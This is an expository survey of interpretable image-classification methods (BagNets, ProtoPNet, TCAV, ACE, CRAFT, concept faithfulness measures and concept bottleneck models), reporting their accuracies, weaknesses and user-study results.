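A BagNet's variables are the amounts of evidence for each label in small squares of the photograph, and it stores no example images. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) altered a standard network so that each output depends on a single square of 9, 17 or 33 pixels a side. The model scores every square for each of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, then averages each label's scores across the squares.

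A heat map of these scores shows exactly how much each square contributed, without any masking or choice of fill colour. The model ignores how the squares are arranged. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five loose wheels would therefore contain more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

A BagNet's *top-5 accuracy*, the share of photographs whose true label is among the model's five highest scores, was 80.5% with squares of 17 by 17 pixels and 87.6% with squares of 33 by 33, compared with 90.1% for VGG-16, which uses the whole picture. A 17-pixel square covers about 0.6% of a 224 by 224 photograph. The correlation between a BagNet's scores and VGG-16's also rose with the size of the squares, from 0.70 at 9 pixels to 0.79 at 17 and 0.88 at 33.

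The highest-scoring squares contained some odd cues. For the tench, a large fish, they often showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. In a misclassified photograph of a cleaver, pieces of cucumber counted as evidence for "Granny Smith".

Small patches reduce accuracy more on some tasks than on others. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) applies the same idea to chest X-rays of 512 by 512 pixels. For pneumonia, its AUROC was 0.815 with patches of 64 pixels a side and 0.906 with patches of 256. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a disease gets a higher score than one without it. But a 256-pixel patch covers a quarter of the X-ray, so a doctor who sees one highlighted learns little about where the problem is.

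Because a BagNet's patch score can't depend on anything outside the patch, researchers have also used BagNets to audit models built on named concepts. However, a deep network still computes the score within each patch. The heat map shows that patches containing fingers counted towards "tench", but a person has to work out that the fingers mattered and not, say, the green behind them.

### When the network's similarity differs from a person's

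The final sums in ProtoPNet and BagNets are exact, so the uncertainty is in the similarity or patch scores being added. Brendel and Bethge had already warned in a footnote that two images with similar activations need not share anything a person would recognise. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested this on ProtoPNet. They argue that for its explanations to make sense, two patches should get a high similarity score exactly when they look alike to a person. Their experiments show that patches can score high without looking alike, and can look alike without scoring high.

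In one experiment, researchers took photographs in which a prototype of a bird's head correctly matched the head. They changed selected pixels by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps, too little for people to notice. The prototype's best match moved to the bird's stomach, although the predicted species stayed correct.

They also tried to move the match of at least one of the five strongest prototypes in each of 200 photographs. They succeeded in 99.5% of the photographs with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. Training on deliberately altered images reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but also lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

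That failure requires someone to craft the changes, but the other experiment used ordinary JPEG compression, which leaves faint traces in an image. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species. The resulting ProtoPNets classified 80% to 82% of test photographs correctly when photographs of the same 100 species were compressed, but only 45% to 50% when none were. They had learned to use compression as a clue to the species. This wasn't visible in the explanations, because a patch from a compressed photograph still looks like a bird's head.

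Compressing a random half of the training images, regardless of species, removed much of the problem. Accuracy on the original photographs was then 76.3% to 77.7%, within two percentage points of ordinary ProtoPNets.

Prototypes are more useful for finding shortcuts that are visible in the patch. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) describes a ProtoPNet trained on bird photographs with misleading patches planted in them. The researchers looked through its 1,509 prototypes and found 27 that focused entirely on the planted patches. A user could then remove those prototypes from the model. Baniecki and Biecek warn in *Birds look like cars* (2025) that attackers can also manipulate prototypes, and that convincing pictures then give users a false sense of security.

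### Evidence from outside the highlighted patch

To show where a prototype matched, ProtoPNet enlarges its 7 by 7 grid of similarity scores to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the highest values. The activations of a single cell often depend on a much larger part of the photograph than the box covers, although viewers naturally assume that the score came from the pixels inside it.

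*Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) tested this by changing only the pixels outside the box and searching for changes that lower the prototype's score. In one example the score fell by 75%. Of the four models tested, ProtoPNet was the most vulnerable on every measure except how far the box moved.

Their remedy runs each training image through the network twice, once whole and once with everything outside the highlighted area masked, and penalises differences between the two similarity maps. This made all four models more robust, but training took about 40% longer.

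Part of the problem is how the software draws the patches. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) found that other methods of tracing a score back to the pixels produced more faithful patches on a deletion test. It also found that an imprecise box can make a model look biased when it isn't, for instance by including background that had little effect on the score.

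Better boxes don't help if the evidence really comes from all over the picture, which is a particular risk in *vision transformers*. These networks divide an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with all the others. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured how much prototype models of this type depend on the exchange. They ran each highlighted region through the network by itself, removing all other patches from the calculation instead of painting over them. They then retrained the last layers under the same restriction. These are some of the accuracies on CUB:

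| Model | Full exchange | Regions isolated | Isolated and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (transformer version) | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
| IsoPartFormer | 92.6% | – | 91.9% |

The drop in accuracy before retraining may exaggerate how much the networks depend on the rest of the picture, because they had never seen isolated regions, just as ordinary classifiers have rarely seen masked photographs. After retraining, PDiscoFormer recovered most of its accuracy, so it can classify images largely without the rest of the picture. ProtoPNet stayed almost 29 points below its original accuracy.

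Another test leads to the same conclusion about the original models. When Tomczyk and colleagues painted over a part with the average colour, five existing prototype models still assigned it 66% to 86% of its original evidence.

IsoPartFormer is their model, designed to prevent this. It divides a bird into six parts, runs each part through the network separately, and compares the results with learned prototypes for each species. Some evidence lies in combinations of parts, so it also scores each of the 15 possible pairs, using only the pixels of the two parts in that pair. The final score is exactly the sum of the part and pair scores.

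With isolation, the model scored 0.7 percentage points lower than with full exchange. A part's score also predicts the effect of removing that part from the photograph, with a rank correlation of 0.94. No competing model had a correlation above 0.34.

This guarantees only the location of the evidence. A high score for the head must come from the head's pixels, but it could depend on the colour of the feathers, the shape of the beak or traces of compression.

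### Whether a prototype keeps its meaning

A viewer who sees a picture of a head will assume that the prototype stands for "head" in other photographs too. *OPAL* (2026) describes two measures that test this assumption. *Consistency* is whether a prototype matches the same labelled body part across photographs of its species, and *stability* is whether it still does so after small disturbances to the image.

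In the comparison by Tomczyk and colleagues, the transformer version of ProtoPNet scored 2.5 out of 100 for consistency and 54.6 for stability, while IsoPartFormer scored 67.8 and 93.4. Most of ProtoPNet's prototypes therefore don't reliably stand for one body part, regardless of what their pictures show. *OPAL* notes that LucidPPN, the most consistent model in its own comparison, may owe part of its lead to training with outlines of the parts.

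Different prototypes can also end up with the same meaning. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) describes how prototypes tend to converge on the most distinctive region, despite training penalties meant to keep them apart. An explanation that seems to offer several reasons may therefore be repeating the same one.

ProtoPool, a successor to ProtoPNet, lets species share prototypes. It also scores each prototype by its highest similarity minus its average similarity over the image, so a prototype that matches everywhere scores low (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025, *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*).

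Specialists may find some prototypes more meaningful than others. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a radiologist rated how specific a ProtoPNet's prototypes were to benign or malignant findings. She considered about 88% of the malignant prototypes good, but only 50% of the benign ones acceptable.

### What people can do with the explanations

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 950 participants to test whether such explanations help people judge a model's predictions. They compared BagNet and ProtoPNet with two other methods. *GradCAM* draws a heat map for an existing network, and *ProtoTree* is a decision tree in which each branching depends on whether a prototype is present.

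In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and decided whether it was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible labels and had to pick the correct one, with the names of the labels hidden. Guessing would give 25%. These are the results for bird photographs:

| | GradCAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that people believed | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
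| Wrong predictions that people believed | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Picked the correct label, when the model had too | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |

With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. GradCAM did best on the four-way choice, even though it is the only post-hoc method of the four. But when the model was wrong, people chose correctly only 26.4% of the time with GradCAM and 32.0% with BagNet.

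Kim and colleagues also asked participants which of four labels BagNet had chosen. BagNet always chooses the label whose heat map has the most total evidence, yet participants identified it only 50.4% of the time when the model was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. The maps for the leading labels looked too similar, so the sum was hard to read even though it was exact.

The participants' ratings of how similar the matched patches looked had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's similarity scores (0.06) and no statistically significant relationship with ProtoPNet's. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of prototype models, reproduces a ProtoTree example in which patches that may look quite different to people have similarity scores of 0.960 to 0.993. The survey describes the problem as unsolved.

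*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects to the design of these studies because fine-grained ratings of vague qualities vary a lot between people, and because HIVE hid the similarity scores that the models use. These objections weaken the evidence about similarity more than they weaken the finding that people believed wrong predictions.

Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk ones. ProtoPNet's largest accuracy loss on bird photographs was well below these margins. But since participants so often believed wrong predictions, their preference is weak evidence that the explanations helped them.

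Tomczyk and colleagues tested whether isolating the parts makes explanations more useful in a pilot study with 33 people. Participants correctly predicted the model's decision 51.5% of the time with IsoPartFormer, 46.5% with ProtoViT, 38.4% with GradCAM and 33.3% with PDiscoFormer. They report a statistically significant difference only between IsoPartFormer and PDiscoFormer.

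## Concepts as variables for explaining an existing classifier

A prototype shows that two patches match, but the viewer has to work out what they share. A named concept, such as "striped", makes the shared property explicit. To explain an existing classifier with such concepts, researchers have to find something in its activations that corresponds to "striped" and then determine how much it contributes to the output.

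### From example images to a direction

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the usual method. An analyst who suspects that a classifier uses stripes collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. Thirty pictures from a search engine can be enough. The analyst runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart.

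Suppose the layer has only two activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$. Two striped photographs give (2, 1) and (3, 2), and two plain ones give (0, 1) and (0, 2). The line that separates them with the widest margin is $a_1 = 1$. Its *normal*, the direction at right angles to it, is (1, 0) when pointing towards the striped side. Kim and colleagues call this direction the *concept activation vector* for "striped". The amount of "striped" in a photograph is how far its activations extend along this direction, so a photograph at (2, 1) has an amount of 2.

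The example images define the concept, whatever the analyst calls it. Kim and colleagues learned a direction from pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes. Pinstripes ranked highest, probably because the direction captured the CEOs' suits as well as the people wearing them.

The separator is also a linear model, so it can put large weights on suppressors. Some researchers avoid this by subtracting the average activations of the random photographs from those of the concept photographs. In the toy example this gives (2.5, 1.5) − (0, 1.5) = (2.5, 0), the same direction as the separator gives, but in a real network the two methods can give different directions.

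### The TCAV score

With a direction in hand, Kim and colleagues measure how the classifier responds to it. Let $h$ be the part of the network that turns the layer's activations $a$ into the score for one label, and let $v$ be the concept direction, scaled to length 1. The *sensitivity* for a photograph $x$ is

$$S(x) = \nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v$$

A label's sensitivity to a concept is the rate at which the label's score rises when the activations move slightly towards the concept. The *TCAV score* (for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) is the share of a class's images whose sensitivity is positive. If moving the activations slightly towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 45 of 50 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9.

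Any set of images produces some direction, even if the images have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random photographs each time. They use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the value they would expect from a meaningless direction. At one layer of a network, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test. The concepts that passed included "red" for fire engines and "female" for aprons, which suggests a gender bias.

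One experiment tested TCAV where the right answer was approximately known. The researchers wrote captions onto photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions in which different shares of the captions were wrong. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions to see how much each relied on the picture. The TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" closely matched these results. When 50 people looked at maps of pixel importance for two of the networks, they correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

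The TCAV score depends on the sign of each sensitivity but not on its size. Suppose the layer in the toy example is the last one and the zebra score is $3a_1 + 4a_2$. The gradient is then (3, 4) for every photograph and the sensitivity to "striped" is always 3, so the TCAV score is 1, as it would be if the sensitivity were always 0.001.

### How much the chosen images matter

A concept direction depends partly on which random photographs the analyst draws. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) prove in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the variance of the direction shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random photographs. The variance of the sensitivities shrinks at the same rate, but that of the TCAV score may not. If the true sensitivity for a photograph being scored is zero, the estimate might be 0.01 in one run and −0.01 in the next, which changes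 whether that photograph counts toward the score. An analyst could get a score of 0.7 on one run and 0.5 on another.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) propose in *α-TCAV* to replace each yes-or-no vote with $\Phi(\alpha S)$, where $\Phi$ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, and $\alpha$ sets its steepness. With $\alpha = 1$, sensitivities of 0.01 and −0.01 count as 0.504 and 0.496, and a sensitivity of 3 counts as almost 1. Based on their analysis, they also challenge the practice of dividing the photographs among many runs and averaging the scores, and suggest using all the photographs to estimate one direction well.

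More photographs don't help if the concept images themselves are unrepresentative. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained one network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, with two collections of labelled images, ADE20k and Pascal. They first fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions, using the hand-labelled concepts in each photograph as variables. These are some of the concepts with the largest weights:

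| Scene | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp | bed, frame, wood, sofa |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water |

The network was the same throughout. One likely cause of the differences is how often each concept appears in each dataset. Dogs, for example, are in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's.

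Ramaswamy and colleagues then computed two directions for each of 32 concepts, one from each collection. The directions detected their concepts well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. But the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of less than 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

In the toy example, two directions can both separate striped photographs from plain ones and still lead to opposite conclusions about whether stripes matter to the zebra score. Along the second direction, (0.8, −0.6), the striped photographs score 1.0 and 1.2, and the plain ones score −0.6 and −1.2. Its sensitivity is 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0, so an analyst who found this direction would conclude that stripes don't matter. For this reason, Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend concept images that resemble the classifier's training data, though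 they admit few such collections exist.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also question whether networks can recognise the concepts that explanations mention. One explanation of "bathroom" uses toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. On a measure of recognition that adjusts for how common each item is, the network scored 43.3 for "bathroom", while linear classifiers trained on another network's activations scored 39.9 for "toilet" and 18.8 for "shower". The median was 37.5 for scenes and 7.6 for concepts. It seems unlikely that a network identifies bathrooms by first finding the shower if showers are so much harder to detect. The researchers conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn. That may be too strict, since several weak cues can add up to a reliable prediction, but the scores do give a reason to doubt explanations that rest on one or two poorly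 recognised concepts.

### Why sensitivity does not reconstruct the output

Even a perfectly estimated direction doesn't show how much of the output the concept accounts for. The zebra photograph at (2, 1) gets a score of 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. The sensitivity to "striped" is 3 and the photograph contains an amount of 2, so stripes contribute 3 × 2 = 6. The other 4 points come from the second activation, which "striped" doesn't cover. The TCAV score of 1 doesn't reflect this gap.

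Testing more concepts doesn't necessarily account for the rest of the score correctly, because the concepts' directions can overlap. Suppose "black and white" has the direction (0.8, 0.6). The photograph's amount is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2, the sensitivity is 4.8, and the contribution is 10.56. With the 6 points from "striped", the two concepts appear to explain 16.56 points of a score of 10.

To get contributions that add up, a method can rebuild the activations from the concepts and run the rest of the network on the result. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, relate three errors that this involves:

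$$\text{completeness error} \leq \text{fidelity error} \leq L \times \text{reconstruction error}$$

The *reconstruction error* is the distance between the original and the rebuilt activations. With "striped" alone, the rebuilt activations are (2, 0), a distance of 1 from the original (2, 1). The *fidelity error* is the resulting gap in the output, here 10 − 6 = 4. $L$ is the most the output can change per unit of distance. For a linear layer, it is the length of the weight vector, $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, so the fidelity error here is at most 5 × 1 = 5.

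The *completeness error* is the smallest gap that any function of the concept amounts could leave. If $a_2$ is half of $a_1$ in every photograph, multiplying the amount of "striped" by 5 always gives the exact score, including 10 for this photograph. The completeness error is then zero, even though the contribution of 6 leaves 4 points unexplained. A set of concepts can therefore be complete, meaning it contains enough information to recover the output, even when the contributions people see don't add up to that output. Kůr and colleagues also show that when the steps from concepts to output are linear, the contributions add up exactly to the rebuilt output, which may differ from the original.

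### Finding concepts without labels

TCAV can test only the concepts that someone thinks of. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, let the network's activations suggest them. Their method, ACE, starts with about 50 photographs of one class:

1. It cuts each photograph into superpixels at three resolutions (15, 50 and 80 segments), to capture whole objects, their parts and their textures.
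2. It enlarges each segment to the network's input size and records its activations.
3. It clusters segments with similar activations and discards those far from any cluster's centre.
4. It treats each remaining cluster as a concept and calculates its TCAV score.

People name the clusters afterwards. For police vans, the important clusters included tyres and the police logo, while asphalt mattered little. For basketball, the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 of the basketball training photographs and found jerseys in 48.

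They also pasted segments from a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes tested, the network correctly labeled more than 80% of these collages. As with BagNets, the arrangement of the parts often made little difference.

ACE puts each segment into a single cluster, although a segment may show several things at once. CRAFT, which Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, developed, allows mixtures. It takes rectangular crops of the photographs that the network assigned to a class, whether correctly or not, and stacks their activations in a table $A$. It then looks for two smaller tables with no negative entries whose product comes close to $A$:

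$$A \approx U W^T$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept direction, and each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept a crop contains. If one concept's direction is (2, 0, 1) and another's is (0, 3, 1), a crop with activations (4, 3, 3) contains 2 units of the first and 1 of the second. Because amounts can't be negative, concepts can only add to each other, which tends to make them easier to recognise as parts.

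To measure a concept's importance, CRAFT repeatedly multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network. The importance, called a *total Sobol index*, is the share of the variation in the output that involves the concept, alone or in combination with others. Unlike TCAV, this accounts for large changes in the amounts. If people can't make sense of a concept, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, which may split the concept into simpler ones.

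A network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". CRAFT traced this to two concepts that Fel and colleagues named "dirt" and "ski pants", which are common in photographs of people shovelling snow. A heat map alone would have highlighted the astronaut's legs without showing which concept the network associated with them. The names are the researchers' interpretation of the image crops, since the factorisation produces only directions and amounts.

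### Scoring whether a set of concepts is complete

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure how much of a classifier's performance survives when only the concept amounts are available. They train a small neural network to turn the amounts back into activations, feed these to the remaining layers of the classifier, and compare the accuracy with the original:

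$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{accuracy from concepts} - \text{chance}}{\text{original accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

For a classifier with 50 labels, chance accuracy is 2%. If the classifier is 90% accurate and the best accuracy achievable from the concepts alone is 68%, completeness is (68 − 2)/(90 − 2) = 0.75.

The completeness score can reveal gaps that TCAV misses. Suppose a classifier detects objects that are red or striped but not both, and each property is independently present half the time. Knowing only whether an object is red predicts the classifier's output no better than chance, so "red" alone has a completeness of 0. Adding "striped" raises it to 1. In TCAV, moving towards "red" can raise the output for some objects and lower it for others, so the concept may look neutral.

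Yeh and colleagues also search for directions that maximise completeness, with a penalty that favours groups of similar image patches. They divide the credit among the concepts using *ConceptSHAP*, which averages how much completeness rises when a concept is added to each possible subset of the others. On film reviews, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. Two consisted mostly of negative phrases, with words such as "awful" and "waste", another contained strong praise, and the fourth seemed to be mainly about the plot. Adding five phrases from the first negative concept to each review lowered the average predicted score from 0.516 to 0.103.

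However, completeness compares accuracies against the true labels, so even a score of 1 doesn't guarantee that the concepts reproduce the original classifier's outputs.

### A stricter test of faithfulness

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja raise another objection to completeness. A reader sees a few concepts with their amounts and importances, and has to combine these mentally. The completeness score is instead computed by feeding the amounts to a neural network, which may find patterns that no reader could. The method ICE (unrelated to the text study of the same name) uses a simpler test, which rebuilds the activations from the concepts and applies the classifier's own last layer to them. Neither test uses the importances given in the explanation, so these could be completely wrong without affecting the score.

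Other methods measure faithfulness by deleting their top concepts and seeing how much the classifier's performance drops. Kumar and Ahuja reject these tests because setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly, and the altered activations may be unlike any that real photographs produce. The same objection applies to masking pixels.

Their alternative, SURF, uses the plainest surrogate possible. For label $i$ it multiplies the amount $p_{i,k}$ of each concept by its importance $\alpha_{i,k}$ and adds up the results:

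$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, p_{i,k}$$

SURF then averages the absolute differences between these scores and the classifier's across all labels. It also converts both sets of scores to probabilities and takes half the sum of their absolute differences, so 0 means identical probabilities and 1 means no overlap. If the classifier gives dog, wolf and fox probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the probability error is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3.

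To check the measure itself, Kumar and Ahuja constructed explanations whose relative faithfulness they knew in advance. The perfect explanation uses the weights of the classifier's last layer. In the toy example, this means one concept with the direction (0.6, 0.8) and an importance of 5. The zebra photograph contains an amount of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and 5 × 2 gives the full score of 10. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the directions as well. These are the probability errors with three surrogates:

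| Surrogate | Perfect | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned network (completeness) | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| Rebuilt activations (ICE) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| Weighted sum (SURF) | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

Only SURF's error rises at each step. ICE's surrogate doesn't distinguish real importances from random ones, and the random explanation even scores as far more faithful than the perfect one under the learned network. This last result is probably related to how the network was trained, since the perfect concepts contain all the information it needed. A version trained towards a different objective scored 0.883 on both explanations. The check also favours SURF, whose weighted sum has the same form as the layer that supplied the perfect explanation, but a measure that gives random importances a perfect score still can't show that an explanation's importances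 are correct.

With random importances, SURF's surrogate still predicted the same label as the classifier 97.5% of the time, so a surrogate can match the classifier's top label while making large errors in everything else.

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods on a network that sorts photographs into 101 categories, with five concepts per category. CDISCO finds directions with a standard matrix decomposition. MCD represents each concept by several directions, and its variant HU-MCD takes its image regions from Segment Anything.

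| Method | Score error | Probability error | Same top label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |

CRAFT and ConceptSHAP had about the same probability error as the completely random explanations in the earlier check. The sparse autoencoder did best, but its lead depends on the network. On VGG-11, an older network, its probability error was 0.567 and it matched the top label only 62.4% of the time. In estimating people's ages from photographs, the sparse autoencoder's surrogate differed from the model by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years. The model's own error against the true ages was 5.14 years.

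Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most methods do badly because they learn each category's concepts only from images of that category. The measured amount of a "cat" concept is then unreliable in photographs of ships, which SURF also uses when evaluating the cat score. As the number of concepts increased, MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off, while several other methods barely improved or got worse.

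CRAFT's importances were arguably never meant as multipliers. A Sobol index is a share of variation and can't be negative, so there is no reason to expect that multiplying it by a concept's amount will give the classifier's score. Part of the measured error may come from this mismatch, and the high agreement on top labels suggests that CRAFT's concepts do carry relevant information. Even so, readers have no simple way to get from the numbers they see to the prediction. SURF also has limits. It covers only the last layer, where the path to the output is linear, and it doesn't measure whether people understand the concepts, so the direction (0.6, 0.8) counts as perfectly faithful even though it may mean nothing to anyone.

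### What people can do with concepts

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how people use concept-based explanations in a study with 125 participants. Each saw a photograph and a list of concepts, marked the concepts that were present, and then guessed which of four scenes the network had predicted. The interface added up the explanation's scores from their answers. A comparison group saw ten example images per scene instead.

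| Explanation | Present concepts recognised | Correct guesses | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

The researchers used only photographs for which the correct concepts led to the network's prediction, so the errors came largely from people overlooking concepts or seeing ones that weren't there. Concepts did little better than example images and took participants longer. When participants could choose the number of concepts in an explanation, 82% picked 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% picked 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a maximum of 32, well below the hundreds that some methods use. This limit rests mainly on participants' preferences and the falling recognition rate, because guesses were about equally accurate with 8 and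 32 concepts.

People may also see different things in a concept that a method discovered by itself. When Ghorbani and colleagues mixed one unrelated segment into a group from the same ACE concept, 30 participants found it 99% of the time. But when participants described a concept in one word, only 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym. In a similar odd-one-out test of CRAFT, where the odd crop came from another concept of the same class, machine-learning experts found it 70% of the time and others 61%. *ConEx* (2026) measures whether people understand a concept the same way by comparing their short descriptions of it. Descriptions of a good concept should be similar to each other and different from those of other concepts. *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025) also asks participants to name concepts, and tests whether they can tell a concept that generalises from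 one that misrepresents what is in the image.

Fel and colleagues tested whether concepts help people learn how a classifier behaves. Participants studied images with the classifier's predictions and explanations, then predicted its output for new images. *VisionLogic* (2025) uses a similar design, with a control group that sees no explanations. Averaged over three sessions, the participants in Fel and colleagues' study predicted the output correctly this often:

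| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| GradCAM heat map | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| ACE | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

CRAFT did best on the first two tasks. The husky classifier had a bias that participants could discover, and they found it more often with concepts than with heat maps. On the fox task, which was to understand complex failures, participants who saw CRAFT's explanations did worse than those who saw none.

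## Classifiers built on concepts, and their accuracy

CRAFT and similar methods look for concepts in a network trained without them, and the concepts they find often account for only part of the network's output. A concept bottleneck model uses concepts to calculate its output, so nobody has to reconstruct their role afterwards, but it may be less accurate than an ordinary network.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the model as two functions:

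$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

A neural network, $g$, turns an image $x$ into a list of concept scores $\hat{c}$. A second model, $f$, turns those scores into a label $\hat{y}$ and has no other access to the image. To convert an ordinary network, Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to one number per concept and train each number to match a human label for that concept. The training images therefore need concept labels as well as ordinary labels, but new images need neither.

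### A prediction and a correction

Suppose a model distinguishes ravens from crows by three concepts, and $f$ is linear. For one photograph, $g$ gives a score of 0.9 for black plumage, 0.2 for large size and 0.6 for a wedge-shaped tail:

| | Score | Raven weight | Raven points | Crow weight | Crow points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black plumage | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Large | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | −1 | −0.2 |
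| Wedge-shaped tail | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 | −1 | −0.6 |
| Constant | | | −2.0 | | 1.0 |
| Total | | | 0.7 | | 1.1 |

The model predicts a crow, with a probability of about 60%. A birdwatcher can see from a fence post in the picture that the bird is large, and changes the score for "large" from 0.2 to 1. The raven total rises to −2 + 0.9 + 3 + 1.2 = 3.1 and the crow total falls to 1 + 0.9 − 1 − 0.6 = 0.3. The model now predicts a raven, with a probability of about 94%.

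With the other two scores fixed, the raven total minus the crow total is 4 × large − 1.2, so the prediction changes from crow to raven once the size score passes 0.3. This threshold is exact for the model, whereas a LIME surrogate could only estimate it.

### Three ways to train the model

Let $c_i$ be the true concepts of training image $x_i$ and $y_i$ its true label. $L_C$ measures the error in the concept scores, summed over all concepts, and $L_Y$ measures the error in the predicted label. Koh and colleagues compare three training methods.

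*Independent* training fits the two functions separately, and $f$ learns from the true concepts:

$$\min_g \sum_i L_C(g(x_i), c_i), \qquad \min_f \sum_i L_Y(f(c_i), y_i)$$

*Sequential* training fits $g$ in the same way, then fits $f$ to the scores that $g$ produces, including its mistakes:

$$\min_f \sum_i L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i)$$

*Joint* training fits both functions at once:

$$\min_{f,g} \sum_i \left[L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i) + \lambda\, L_C(g(x_i), c_i)\right]$$

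In joint training, $\lambda$ sets how much concept error counts. As it approaches zero, the result is an ordinary network. At 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues chose for birds, a reduction of 0.1 in the label error offsets an increase of up to 10 in the total concept error. Joint training can therefore adjust the concept scores to make the labels more accurate.

### Results on knees and birds

One test used 36,369 knee X-rays. The model predicted ten findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and used them to grade the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3. The other test used CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, with 112 yes/no concepts such as wing colour. The table gives the root mean square error for the knee grades and the share of birds assigned the wrong species, so lower is better for both.

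| Model | Knee grade | Bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network that also predicts the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

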